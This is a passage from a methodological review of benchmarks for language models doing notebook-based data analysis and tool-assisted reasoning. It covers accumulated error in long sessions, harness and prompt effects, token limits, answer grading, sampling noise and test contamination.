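| Average of all 18 models | 48.5 | 47.0 | 32.3 |

The pattern only partly fits accumulated error, which should already have lowered scores in the middle group. The average there fell by just 1.5 points, and seven models scored higher than in the shortest group. The later drop could also come from harder steps, because GPT-4 had to order the steps in its notebooks from easiest to hardest. It is unclear whether the groups contain whole tasks of different lengths or steps at different positions, but steps at different positions seem more likely because CIBench's tasks average about eight questions.

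Comparing the drop in end-to-end mode with the drop in oracle mode, where the context holds correct earlier code, would help explain why scores fall in later steps. An equally sharp drop in oracle mode would mean that the later steps are simply harder, while a much smaller one would point to accumulated error.

A second analysis raises doubts about how much CIBench measures that simpler tests don't. Its scores correlate above 0.7 with scores on six tests that involve no notebook session: GSM8K and MATH for mathematics, HumanEval and MBPP for short programs, BBH for reasoning, and IFEval for following instructions. The correlations are particularly strong for HumanEval and GSM8K. A correlation of 0.7 means one set of scores accounts for about half of the variation in the other.

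A model's HumanEval score may largely predict its place on CIBench because both reflect general ability, even if notebook sessions require skills of their own. Larger and better-trained models tend to do better at almost everything, and CIBench's models range from Llama-2-7B to GPT-4. Across so wide a range, even tests of quite different skills will correlate. The correlation alone therefore does not show that CIBench measures little that is new, or that a developer could skip the notebook sessions.

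The correlations are consistent with both readings, but comparing models with nearly equal scores on HumanEval and GSM8K could help distinguish them. If the gaps between these models' CIBench scores were larger than the variation across repeated runs of one model, and the same models also led on a separate session benchmark, that would be good evidence of a distinct skill. If the gaps disappeared on the second benchmark, they were probably due to noise or quirks of CIBench's scoring. A training experiment would provide stronger evidence. If practice at tracking changes to data raised a model's session scores but did not change its HumanEval and GSM8K scores, general ability could not be the whole explanation.

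### What earlier benchmarks hold fixed

Earlier benchmarks test only some of the five demands. DS-1000 has a thousand separate data-science coding questions. InfiAgent-DABench gives the model data files, but each question about them is independent of the others. ARCADE places requests in notebooks. MINT gives the model several turns to solve each of 586 problems, with an interpreter and feedback in ordinary language.

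| Benchmark | What the evaluator holds fixed | What the model has to manage |
|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | A self-contained question | One piece of code |
| InfiAgent-DABench | A data file and a separate question | The analysis for that question |
| ARCADE | A notebook context | Code that fits the context |
| MINT | One problem at a time | Several attempts, using output and feedback |
| CIBench, end-to-end mode | A sequence of connected requests | Its own code, variables and data throughout |

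MINT tests repair more directly than the other three early designs, but each problem starts from scratch, so a mistake in one can't affect the next. ARCADE requires a model to read existing code, as an analyst taking over a colleague's notebook would. *DSAgentBench* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) still classes ARCADE as a static benchmark in which the model has no intermediate state to manage.

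These limits can be useful. A developer testing whether a model can write correct Pandas code is better off with DS-1000 than with a notebook session, where a wrong answer might come from a lost variable. But DS-1000 results don't measure how well the model would handle a session.

### Long sessions in LongDS-Bench

LongDS-Bench contains 68 tasks with 2,225 requests, an average of about 33 per task, which is four times CIBench's average. Xu and colleagues based the tasks on notebooks from Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions and datasets. On average, the earliest step a request depends on is 11 requests back. In one analysis of Netflix's markets, request 24 starts from the top markets found in request 23 but needs the scores from request 12, which a penalty later changed.

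Five models were tested on the tasks in a stateful session. Gemini-3.1-Pro had the highest average accuracy, 48.5%, followed by GPT-5.4 at 43.5%. Each score has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the order is uncertain. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the five models, graded the answers against the references, and its verdicts matched people's in 93% of 450 checked cases. It came last, so any bias in its own favour can't have helped it much.

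Accuracy was lower on requests that changed or restored something than on those that set up a new definition or result:

| Type of request | Average accuracy of the five models (%) |
|---|---:|
| Establish a new definition or result | 44.4 |
| Change a definition from now on | 32.2 |
| Make a temporary assumption | 28.5 |
| Return to an earlier version | 22.2 |

Changes of instruction probably account for some of this difference. But requests to return to an earlier version also tend to come later in a session, when more errors have built up, because the earlier version has to exist first. Comparing different types of request at the same point in a session would separate the two effects.

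Accuracy fell by nearly 47 points between the first and last tenth of a session. If one error spoiled everything after it, as in the earlier calculation, a 94% success rate per request would produce the five models' overall average of 41% over 33 requests, but accuracy would drop by about 75 points. So some errors must get repaired or not spread to later requests, or the sessions must differ greatly in difficulty, which would also flatten the curve. GPT-5.4's scores of 77.9% on education tasks and 10.5% on sports tasks are clear evidence of such differences.

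Xu and colleagues had OpenAI's coding agent Codex sort 3,207 wrong answers by cause. Between 52% and 69% of each model's errors came from managing the long session, rather than from coding, statistics or planning within one request. In the largest group of errors, a step was correct in itself but used a wrong earlier result. Models also often chose the wrong version of a definition or table. They forgot earlier information less often, which suggests that a longer memory alone would not fix the problem. People who labelled 200 cases without seeing Codex's labels agreed with Codex 81.5% of the time, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the exact shares.

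In another experiment, Xu and colleagues tested whether a reset helps by clearing GPT-5.4's variables and loaded data at one point in each session while keeping the conversation. Accuracy on the remaining requests rose slightly in sessions where the model had originally done badly or moderately well, and fell a lot where it had done well. They conclude that a reset can remove corrupted data but also destroys useful work.

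This is plausible, but they grouped the sessions by the same scores they used as the baseline. Chance alone would then tend to raise low scores and lower high ones, as with Zeng and colleagues' simple and harder problems. A second run without a reset would show how much of the change was due to the reset.

### Long analyses from a single request

Three other benchmarks test whether a model can carry out a long analysis when it receives the whole assignment at once. The model chooses its own steps, so errors can still accumulate, but no user changes the instructions halfway through. The table includes LongDS-Bench for comparison. The tasks and scoring rules differ, so a lower score on one benchmark doesn't mean it is harder than the others.

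| Benchmark | Tasks | Best result | Prominent causes of failure |
|---|---:|---|---|
| LongDS-Bench | 68 | Gemini-3.1-Pro, 48.5% | Wrong earlier results, wrong version of a definition or table |
| DAComp | 210 | GPT-5, 43.5 on data engineering and 50.8 on analysis | Wrong links between tables, errors in calculation |
| AgenticDataBench | 344 | Codex with Kimi-K2.5, 48.8% | Errors in statistics and data checks, timeouts, failed repairs |
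| DSAgentBench | 275 | Claude-4.6-Sonnet, 56.7% | Trouble controlling the screen, errors in code and reasoning |

*DAComp* (Lei, Meng and colleagues, 2025) measures accumulated error most directly. It gives models 110 data-engineering tasks and 100 open-ended business questions. In 30 of the engineering tasks, the model has to build a database pipeline from scratch that turns raw tables into cleaned tables, and then into the tables that analysts use. Each pipeline receives two scores. The first score comes from testing each component with correct inputs. The second comes from checking the components in order and giving no credit to any that depends on a faulty one.

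| Model | Score with correct inputs | Score when earlier errors count |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 62.0 | 30.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 55.3 | 27.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 50.0 | 22.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.3 | 1.3 |

GPT-5 lost half its score because components that worked by themselves depended on others that didn't. Both DAComp scores apply to the same code, so comparing them isolates this effect better than comparing CIBench's two modes. The stricter score counts every upstream fault as harmful, so it may penalise a component that used only the correct part of a faulty table. Most of Qwen3-8B's components failed even with correct inputs, so accumulated error was not its main problem.

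*AgenticDataBench* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) contains 102 tasks drawn from real work at the financial-technology company Ant Group and 242 generated tasks. The study paired three models with four sets of agent software. One of these, Smolagents, works in a notebook that keeps data loaded between steps, while the others often write a separate program for each step and read the file again. On marketing tasks, where many files are about a gigabyte or larger, all three models scored highest with Smolagents. Kimi-K2.5, for example, scored 43.5% with it and between 32.2% and 35.4% with the others.

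A stateful session therefore seems to save work on large files, but it also gives the model more to keep track of. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the four sets of software also had different prompts and time limits. When Sun and colleagues allowed more time per step on a sample of tasks that had timed out, scores did not improve significantly, so slow loading may have used up time without causing the model to fail.

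In DSAgentBench, the model works at a simulated desktop, where it has to open programs, click and type. Rahman and colleagues divide the benchmark's tasks into 119 with a single stage, such as drawing a chart, and 156 with several, such as loading data, transforming it and then charting it. All nine leading models did better on single-stage tasks. Claude-4.6-Sonnet's success rate fell from 63.9% on single-stage tasks to 51.2% on multi-stage ones, and GPT-5's fell from 39.5% to 22.4%. Three people who tried the tasks averaged 85.1% overall.

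The scores reflect skill at using a desktop as well as skill at data analysis. Open models solved at most 1% of the tasks, and 97–98% of their failures came from misreading or mishandling the desktop. Stronger models failed for a wider range of reasons, including faulty code and reasoning. A model with a low score could therefore still do well in an ordinary notebook.

### The same task as one question and as a session

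None of these four benchmarks gives a model the same task both as a session and as a single question. DSAgentBench compares different tasks, and multi-stage tasks may be harder for reasons unrelated to their length. DAComp scores the same code twice, but the model receives the assignment in only one form.

An evaluator could adapt LongDS-Bench to make this comparison by giving each request to the same model in three forms:

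- in the ordinary session, with the model's own earlier work
- in the same session, but with correct tables from the earlier steps
- as a separate question, with correct tables and every definition written out

Suppose accuracy was 45% in the first form, 65% in the second and 80% in the third. The 20-point gain from supplying correct tables would mostly reflect accumulated error. The other 15 points would reflect the difficulty of working out which definitions and tables a request refers to. Supplying the tables without the code that produced them would keep the model from copying a worked example.

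The evaluator could also combine all the requests into one long assignment to test whether knowing the whole plan in advance helps a model. A model that knows it will need the original prices in step 9 can save a copy in step 2, which a user in a real session may not think to request.

### Questions with several defensible answers

Most of the sessions described so far have one reference answer per request, but real analyses often don't. Suppose the shop's manager asks whether customers spent more after a discount. Before the discount, there were five orders of £10 each. Afterwards, there were four of £9 and one of £34. The mean order rose by 40%, to £14, but the median fell by 10%, to £9. The mean is the better measure for someone interested in revenue, and the median for someone interested in the typical customer. The analyst also has to decide which weeks to compare and whether to include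 orders that customers returned.

Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by wording each LongDS-Bench request so that only one answer follows from it. This makes the scores more reliable, but it doesn't test the judgement needed to choose a method. Lei and colleagues instead had experts list acceptable approaches to DAComp's open-ended questions, an average of 12.7 per task across its parts. A language model picks the approach that best matches the answer and scores the answer by that approach's criteria. Lei and colleagues checked the lists for gaps using answers from five models. A sound but unusual method could still lose marks, although more general criteria are meant to cover such cases.

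An analysis can contain errors even when its final answer is acceptable. *SCIRIGOR* (Liu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about food-delivery work in extreme heat. The statistical model stores its estimate and two confidence limits on a logarithmic scale, so all three need converting to percentages. An AI system might convert only the estimate and still correctly write that workload rose by 18.0%, with an interval from 12.6% to 23.6%. Checking only that sentence would miss the unconverted limits in the results file, about 0.12 and 0.21, and the wrong range in the chart.

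SCIRIGOR has 100 cases from 27 published articles. For each case, the system receives a question and data and must submit code, numerical results, a chart and a list of claims. The evaluator reruns the code and traces each claim back through the results and the chart to the data. It scores each link in this chain from 0 to 1, and the chain receives the score of its lowest-scoring link. If the experts have approved several methods, the evaluator uses the complete chain with the highest score.

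For example, suppose a claim's calculation could follow either of two approved methods. The links score 1.0, 0.9 and 0.4 under one method, and 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7 under the other. Each chain gets the score of its weakest link, so the first scores 0.4 and the second 0.7. The calculation gets the higher of the two, 0.7. If the chart's chain scores 0.5, the claim can't score more than 0.5. When a system uses a sound method that isn't on the approved list, experts can add it and rescore the submission.

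The best of 11 configurations, GPT-5.5 with very high reasoning effort, fully supported all its claims in 18% of cases. The standard is demanding because one faulty link fails a case. Most failures began early. Across ten full runs, 48% of the unsuccessful attempts first went wrong when selecting or transforming the data, and another 30% did not run properly or left out required files.

Checking a system's claims against its own results barely helped to find these errors. Claims matched the results in 91.8% of attempts with correct results and 91.0% of those with incorrect ones. Checking charts helped slightly more, since they matched the results in 97.3% of attempts with correct results and 82.2% of those with incorrect ones. To find most of the errors, an evaluator has to recompute the results from the original data.

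## How prompts, budgets and software settings change scores

Two published scores can differ because only one of the models had an interpreter. They can also differ because the tests allowed different numbers of attempts, different amounts of text or different software. These last three differences are confounds, meaning that the evaluator did not set out to study them but they could explain the gap in scores, and some confounds are large enough to reverse a ranking.

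### Attempts and error messages

A harness can stop after the model's first piece of code, or it can return the error message and let the model try again. CIBench allows retries, and Zhang and colleagues tested their effect by varying the number of tries. Every measure improved with more tries. Most models improved notably on the second try, particularly in executable rate, numeric accuracy and chart score. Zhang and colleagues chose three tries to balance performance and testing time.

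Three tries with error messages and one try without them are different tests, because they reward different abilities. Suppose two models answer the same questions, and each retry repairs half of the remaining crashes:

| | Model A (%) | Model B (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct on the first try | 60 | 70 |
| Code crashes on the first try | 30 | 5 |
| Code runs but gives a wrong value | 10 | 25 |
| Correct after three tries | 82.5 | 73.8 |

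Model B leads by 10 points when models get one try but trails by almost 9 when they get three. Retries barely help Model B because when its code runs but returns a wrong value, there is no error message for it to react to. The one-try score is more useful to someone who will paste the code into another program, and the three-try score is more useful to someone who will let the model keep working in a notebook.

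Giving a model three tries with feedback also differs from measuring pass@3, because a model that retries after a crash must submit one final answer without learning whether it is right.

A test of how much an interpreter improves scores should let the model see error messages, since they are part of what the interpreter provides. The model should still get the same number of final answers with and without the interpreter. If it can resubmit a wrong answer only when it has Python, the benefit of extra attempts will look like a benefit of code. Evaluators can also publish the score after each attempt without doing more runs, since one run with three attempts contains all three scores.

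### Tokens, time and money

Token limits vary widely between recent studies. Cheng and colleagues, who trained TRICE-30B, allowed 80,000 tokens and up to 128 calls per rollout. Hwang, Lee and Kang (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code*, allowed 32,000 tokens. Liao and colleagues allowed eight turns of 4,096 tokens each during training, or about 33,000 in total.

A tight token limit can favour code because a short program can replace a long calculation in words. Suppose a model can solve the same 75 of 100 problems with code or in words if it has enough tokens. Its solutions with code all fit within 32,000 tokens, but 15 of its solutions in words need between 32,000 and 80,000. Using code then raises its score by 15 points under a 32,000-token limit but makes no difference under an 80,000-token limit. Python shortens the solutions in this example, but it doesn't let the model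 solve any problem it couldn't solve in words under the higher limit.

Cheng and colleagues and Hwang and colleagues both report BeyondAIME scores for two Qwen reasoning models:

| Model | Python | Score with 32,000 tokens (%) | Score with 80,000 tokens (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | No | 45.8 | 54.3 | +8.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Yes | 47.8 | 50.3 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | No | 54.1 | 71.8 | +17.7 |

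With Python, the 4B model's score rose by 2.0 points in one study and fell by 4.0 in the other. The lower limit probably hurt the run without Python more, but shorter calculations can't be the whole explanation, because the model hardly ever ran code in Cheng and colleagues' tests. The change of sign could also be due to chance, since the 95% intervals on Hwang and colleagues' two scores extend almost 9 points in each direction.

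Hwang and colleagues report that their trained model, THINC-4B, which does nearly all its reasoning in code, beats Qwen3-235B-Thinking on four of five benchmarks. On BeyondAIME, THINC-4B scores 56.1%, which is 2 points above the larger model under the same token limit but almost 16 points below the larger model's score in the other study, which allowed 80,000 tokens. The two studies may have used different releases of the larger model or different sampling settings, so the token limit may not explain all of the 17.7-point difference between the larger model's scores. Even so, THINC-4B's lead may depend on a limit that is too low for the larger model.

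An evaluator also has to decide whether to hold tokens, time or cost equal when comparing runs with and without code. Suppose a model that generates 100 tokens per second solves a problem in words with 20,000 tokens, taking 200 seconds. With Python it writes 5,000 tokens in 50 seconds, then waits five minutes for a search to finish. Only the Python run fits within a limit of 10,000 tokens, but it would exceed a limit of 250 seconds, which the run in words would meet. Which run is cheaper depends on the price of sandbox time and on how often the server has to reprocess the context after a call.

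Comparisons between models raise the same problem. *SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 146 data-analysis problems from spatial biology, which studies where genes are active within a tissue. The last two columns of the table below combine its figures for accuracy, time and cost.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Seconds per attempt | Dollars per attempt | Correct answers per hour | Correct answers per dollar |
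|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.4 | 123.8 | 0.143 | 11.2 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.0 | 89.2 | 0.037 | 13.7 | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 27.4 | 55.8 | 0.020 | 17.7 | 13.7 |
| Grok-4 | 22.8 | 173.2 | 0.048 | 4.7 | 4.8 |

Opus 4.5 ranks first on accuracy, third per hour and last per dollar. The per-hour and per-dollar figures don't predict accuracy when models have the same time or spending limit, because GPT-5.1 might never solve some of the problems that Opus 4.5 solves, even with more attempts.

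The best control is to report accuracy at several token limits, which an evaluator can do from one run with a generous limit. To get the score at a lower limit, such as 32,000 tokens, the evaluator counts as wrong any rollout that had not finished by then. The result is approximate if the model is given its limit and would have used fewer tokens under a lower one.

### Sessions that keep or lose their variables

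Cheng and colleagues ran code in a stateful session. Liao and colleagues started a new process for every call, with a limit of 30 seconds and 1 GB of memory. When TRICE-30B counted the necklaces a second time, it could reuse a list from an earlier call. In Liao and colleagues' sandbox, it would have had to rebuild that list.

May, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts*, measured how much this difference can matter. In their main task, a model must choose the most valuable set of items that stays under a weight limit. The items' properties are hidden until the model's code calls an inspection function. May and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on worked examples from stateful sessions and another on examples from stateless ones. They tested both copies in both kinds of session on the same 25 problems and varied how many function calls a single piece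 of code could make. A score of 1 means the model found the best possible set.

| Session in training | Session in the test | Up to 80 function calls | Up to 25 function calls |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Stateful | Stateful | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Stateful | Stateless | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Stateless | Stateless | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Stateless | Stateful | 0.23 | 0.12 |

Each problem has 40 to 65 items. With a limit of 80 function calls, the first copy could inspect all of them in one go, so losing its variables afterwards mainly made it repeat work, and it used 4.4 times as many tokens as in a stateful session. With a limit of 25, the harness stopped the code partway down the list, the reset deleted the partial record, and the model started again at the top. It made 681 inspections per problem on average but reached only about 26 different items. An evaluator who tested only the limit of 80 would have seen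 a moderate loss and missed the collapse at 25.

The copy trained in stateless sessions did worse when its variables persisted, so stateful sessions are not better for every model. Each kind of session also came with its own instructions and examples in the prompt, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the session type. The result is still good evidence that evaluators should report how a model's training sessions worked, if they know, and, if they trained the model themselves, test it in both kinds of session.

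### Time limits, memory and library versions

A time limit can matter a lot for the necklace program, because the program's work doubles with each extra bead. If 16 beads take a tenth of a second, 25 take about 51 seconds. That would exceed the time limit in Liao and colleagues' sandbox, so the model would need to use Burnside's lemma instead.

Liao and colleagues also list a limit of 1,024 characters per piece of code. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, programs average 325 tokens for MiniMax-M2.7 and 137 for GPT-OSS-120B. At three or four characters per token, a typical MiniMax-M2.7 program would be close to the limit or over it, while a typical GPT-OSS-120B program would be well under it.

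The output that the sandbox returns to the model can also affect scores. A notebook automatically displays the value of the last line, but Liao and colleagues' interpreter returns only what a program prints. A model that writes notebook-style code could run correct code there and get no output back. Python normally sends error messages and printed output through separate channels, so a harness that passes on only the printed output would hide errors from the model.

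Evaluations also differ in the speed of the machine they use. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers two coding models, lists 2 processors and 8 GB of memory per task for most of its benchmarks, but 32 processors and 48 GB for one with heavier tasks. The developers found that problems with the test infrastructure could make scores vary widely between single runs. They averaged four runs and repaired some of the test environments, for example where an outside server limited the number of downloads.

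Code that works in one version of a library can fail in another. CIBench's sandbox has Pandas 1.5.3, in which `df.corr()` skips text columns when it calculates correlations. From version 2.0, the same line raises an error if the table contains ordinary text. `DataFrame.map`, which applies a function to every cell, first appeared in version 2.1, so if a recent model used it, the code would crash in CIBench's sandbox. An evaluator who reruns CIBench on current models may therefore underestimate them. Naming the installed versions in the prompt would make the test fairer without changing the reference answers.

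### Calls that never run

A model can write correct code and still fail because the harness doesn't recognise the call. In Liao and colleagues' format, the code must be enclosed in Python tags, and it doesn't run if the model omits the closing tag. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents, reports that its harness rejected 3.3% of tool calls across 14 models.

An average like this can hide large differences. Workman and colleagues counted about seven format errors per attempt for two versions of Grok and none for GPT-5.2. The Grok models reached the 100-step limit in 119 attempts, about 14% of their total, and failed every time. No other model reached it. After checking the logs by hand, Workman and colleagues blamed the models rather than unclear instructions. That justifies counting the errors against Grok as a product, but it doesn't show how well Grok analyses the data. Testing Grok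 with a second call format that it follows more reliably would help to measure that.

### The same model in different harnesses

Products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, combine a model with a harness that includes long instructions, several tools and rules for recovering from errors. Workman and colleagues ran two Claude models on the same problems in a basic harness and in Claude Code, and ran one of them in a third harness from their own company, LatchBio:

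| Harness | Opus 4.5 (%) | Sonnet 4.5 (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Basic | 38.4 | 28.3 |
| Claude Code | 48.1 | 45.1 |
| Latch | 61.7 | not tested |

Opus 4.5's score differed by 23.3 points between harnesses, more than the gap between the best and worst of the seven models in the basic harness. Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code also beat Opus 4.5 in the basic harness, so someone comparing those two scores would wrongly pick Sonnet.

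The Latch result should be treated with some caution because the same company built both the harness and the benchmark. Its lead is largest on quality control, where Opus 4.5 scored 55.8% with Latch and 30.0% with Claude Code. Workman and colleagues link success on these problems to choosing suitable cutoffs for discarding poor data, and a few lines of expert advice in a harness could supply them. Claude Code scored higher on spatial analysis, at 66.7% to 57.4%, although the intervals on both scores are wide.

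A preregistered study, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), found effects of similar size. It compared three harnesses, which it calls scaffolds, across five models on GAIA, a set of questions for general AI assistants. One harness was ReAct, another wrote a plan before carrying it out, and the third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. Changing the harness moved Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on the harder questions by as much as 28 points. The researchers had predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the harness, but Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model in the study, gained the most from the structured designs on those questions. The three-role design probably also uses more tokens than ReAct, so some of this effect may come from the budget.

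A change in ranking matters more to a buyer than a change in scores. Sun and colleagues found that the best model for data analysis depended on the harness. Kimi-K2.5 came first in Codex, Qwen3.5 in Smolagents, and Claude 4.6 in the other two. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how closely rankings of the same models agree across harnesses, with 1 meaning full agreement. Agreement was 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark and 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents rerun the code behind published research. CORE-Bench Hard is much closer to notebook work, so its higher figure is mildly reassuring, but both estimates have wide margins of error.

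Small tests can exaggerate these effects. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o solved 4 fewer of 15 customer-service tasks when the researchers changed the harness. But when they repeated a different test without changing anything, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 13 tasks instead of 11.

One way to control for the harness is to use the same one for every model, as Claw-Eval does, with no prompts or retry rules written for particular models. Claw-Eval avoids product harnesses because they change with each release, which makes old scores impossible to reproduce. A shared harness can still put some models at a disadvantage, because a model can fail in a set-up that differs from its training, as May and colleagues' experiment shows. It is therefore safer to evaluate models in at least two harnesses each, though an evaluation of a product should include the product's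 own harness.

### Instructions in the prompt

A prompt that offers a tool can lower a model's score even if the model never calls the tool, as happened on BeyondAIME. Prompts that prescribe how to use the tool may have larger effects. Qwen3.5-27B scored 64.0% on AIME 2025 when Hwang and colleagues gave it a prompt with three sample solutions in which code does almost all the reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B, a model from the same family with a third of the parameters, scored 85.8% in Cheng and colleagues' tests while reasoning in words.

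The token limits differed, so the prompt may not explain the whole gap. But Hwang and colleagues report that THINC-4B beats its teacher by an average of 13.4 points, and they measured the teacher only with this prompt. A fairer baseline would include the teacher's score with an ordinary prompt. An evaluator can write two or three reasonable prompts before the test, run all of them, and report the spread of scores. Choosing the best prompt only for the run with tools would inflate the measured gain from tools.

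### Matching answers by rule or by model

Matching answers with a program takes little compute and is consistent, but the program can reject a correct decimal when the reference is an exact expression, such as (1 − √2)/2 in MATH. Because code tends to produce decimals, this can lower the score with Python more than the score without it. Suppose a model finds the right value for 400 of 500 problems without Python and for 410 with it. The program rejects 2 of the 400 and 15 of the 410 because of their form. The scores are then 79.6% without Python and 79.0% with it, so a real gain of 2 points appears as a loss of 0.6 points.

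A language model used as a judge can correctly match −0.2071 to (1 − √2)/2, since the two agree to four decimal places. It can also accept a wrong answer because it is close or comes with a confident explanation. A judge that is right 93% of the time, about as often as the one used for LongDS-Bench, would misgrade 35 of 500 problems. If those mistakes favoured one condition, they would be more than enough to hide a 2-point gain.

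Evaluators can combine the methods by applying the rule first and sending only the rejected answers to the judge. This saves money and keeps exact matches independent of the judge. But it can only raise scores, so it doesn't correct a rule that is too generous, such as CIBench's, which accepts 15 when the answer is 5. People should check a random sample of accepted and rejected answers from each condition to catch both kinds of mistake.

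### BixBench with and without the notebook

The scoring procedure can also change which ability a benchmark measures. In BixBench, a set of data-analysis tasks from biology, an agent analyses the data in a notebook and writes an answer in its own words, and a judge compares this with an expert's answer. In the multiple-choice version, a second model uses the agent's work to choose one of the listed options.

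In the original procedure, the second model sees the agent's answer, the options and the executed notebook. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the AI Scientist*, withheld the notebook when they tested their own agent. Suppose the agent's code correctly computes 0.04, but the agent writes 0.4 in its answer, and both values are options. A second model that can read the notebook may choose 0.04 and give the agent credit, but without the notebook it will choose 0.4. The original procedure therefore rewards an analysis that supports the right option even if the agent reported it badly, whereas withholding the notebook tests only whether the written answer points to that option. A lucky answer that the notebook contradicts could then get credit.

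Weidener and colleagues report three scores for their agent:

| Scoring | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---:|
| Written answer, marked by a judge | 48.8 |
| Multiple choice, with an "insufficient information" option | 55.1 |
| Multiple choice, without that option | 64.4 |

The second model did no data analysis, so the rise of 15.6 points from the first row to the last doesn't reflect better analysis. Some of it may come from near misses that the judge rejected but were still closest to the right option. Guessing could account for much of the rest. With four options, for example, choosing at random for every answer the judge marked wrong would add 12.8 points. Weidener and colleagues treat the multiple-choice scores as secondary and consider the written answers closest to real scientific work.

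Written answers are hard to grade when a question allows several methods, because reasonable methods can give different results. One BixBench question asks what percentage of microRNAs, small molecules that regulate genes, differ significantly between patients and healthy people. The original study measured 175 of them. If 23 differ, the answer is 13.1%, but an analyst who first removes 15 that were barely detectable would get 14.4%. The agent usually failed this question and a similar one, but consistently solved two others that used the same data and specified the statistical corrections. Weidener and colleagues attribute the failures to the questions' wording. They have an interest in that explanation, but the results fit it. They recommend that benchmarks publish the code behind each reference answer and accept a range of values where reasonable methods differ.

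### Noise from a small set of problems

Even a test with perfectly matched settings has random error. If a model solves 90% of 30 problems, the standard error from the choice of problems is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 30) = 0.055

or about 5.5 percentage points. A different set of 30 equally hard problems could easily have given 85% or 95%.

Repeating the test on the same problems removes only part of this error. With n problems and k rollouts of each,

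(standard error)² = (B + W/k) / n

where B measures how much the model's chance of success varies from problem to problem, and W measures how much its results vary between rollouts of one problem. More rollouts shrink only the second term. Suppose the model always solves 27 of the problems and never solves the other three. W is then zero, and the standard error stays at 5.5 points after a thousand rollouts. If it instead had a 90% chance on every problem, B would be zero, and 16 rollouts would reduce the error to 1.4 points.

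Real results are often closer to the first case. Hwang and colleagues ran 16 rollouts per problem on AIME 2024 and reported a score of 90.6% for Qwen3-235B-Thinking, with a 95% margin of 9.8 points. The simple formula gives a margin of about 10.4 points for a single rollout, so the 15 extra rollouts per problem made the result only slightly more precise. To guarantee a reduction in the standard error from 5.5 to 1.4 points, an evaluation would need about 480 problems.

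This error matters for claims about competition mathematics in general. Someone who only wants to know how a model did on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 can ignore B. A paired comparison of the same problems with and without the tool cancels much of B.

Training the same model twice gives different results, which adds more noise to claims about a training method. Liao and colleagues trained their 4B model five times and got an average mathematics score of 55.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points between training runs. This standard deviation doesn't measure how much the score would change with other problems.

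### Settings to report

A reader can judge whether two scores are comparable if each report states:

- the exact model version, sampling settings and full prompt
- the number of attempts, and what the model saw between them
- the limits on tokens, calls and time, and how often rollouts hit each one
- whether the session kept its variables, and the sandbox's memory, processors, network access and library versions
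- the harness and its version, and the share of calls it rejected
- the rules for matching answers, and the judge model and its prompt if there was one
- the number of problems and of rollouts per problem, with a margin of error that includes the choice of problems

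## Leaked answers, familiar data and the choice of problems

The measured gain from tools can be misleading even when two runs have matching prompts, budgets and software, because the problems can favour one run. The usual concern is contamination, where a model's training data contained test problems, their answers or close copies.

### How remembered answers change the gain

Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 new problems without Python and 80 with it, a tool gain of 20 points. Now suppose half of the problems had leaked into its training data, that they are no easier or harder than the rest, and that the model reproduces every leaked answer correctly. It gets those 50 right in both runs. On the other 50, it solves 30 without Python and 40 with it. Its scores rise to 80% and 90%, and the tool gain falls to 10 points.

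If the model has memorized a share m of the answers, a true gain of G from Python shrinks to a measured gain of (1 − m)G, because Python can't raise the score on problems the model already gets right.

This assumes that the model recalls leaked answers equally well in both runs. If having Python leads it to work out the leaked problems instead of recalling the answers, it solves only 40 of those 50, and the gain disappears. The gain can also grow if the training data contained solutions written in code, because the model may have memorized programs that help only when it can run them.

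| What the model remembers | Without Python (%) | With Python (%) | Tool gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 60 | 80 | +20 |
| 50 answers, in both runs | 80 | 90 | +10 |
| 50 answers, but only when it has no Python | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| 50 programs, useful only with Python | 60 | 90 | +30 |

An evaluator who suspects contamination therefore can't correct for it by adding a few points to the measured gain.

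### Models that can finish the question

The MATH problems have had years to spread online. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models had been trained on them by giving each model only the start of each problem. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest of the question, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7. Llama3.1-8B made up a different question.

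The table shows how often two models reproduced the rest of a problem exactly from its first 60%.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Llama3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 problems but only 2.0% of the shortened LiveMathBench ones. This gap is strong evidence that the model had seen the MATH questions, but weaker evidence that it remembered the answers, because a model that can fill in the missing part of a question can then solve it without remembering the answer.

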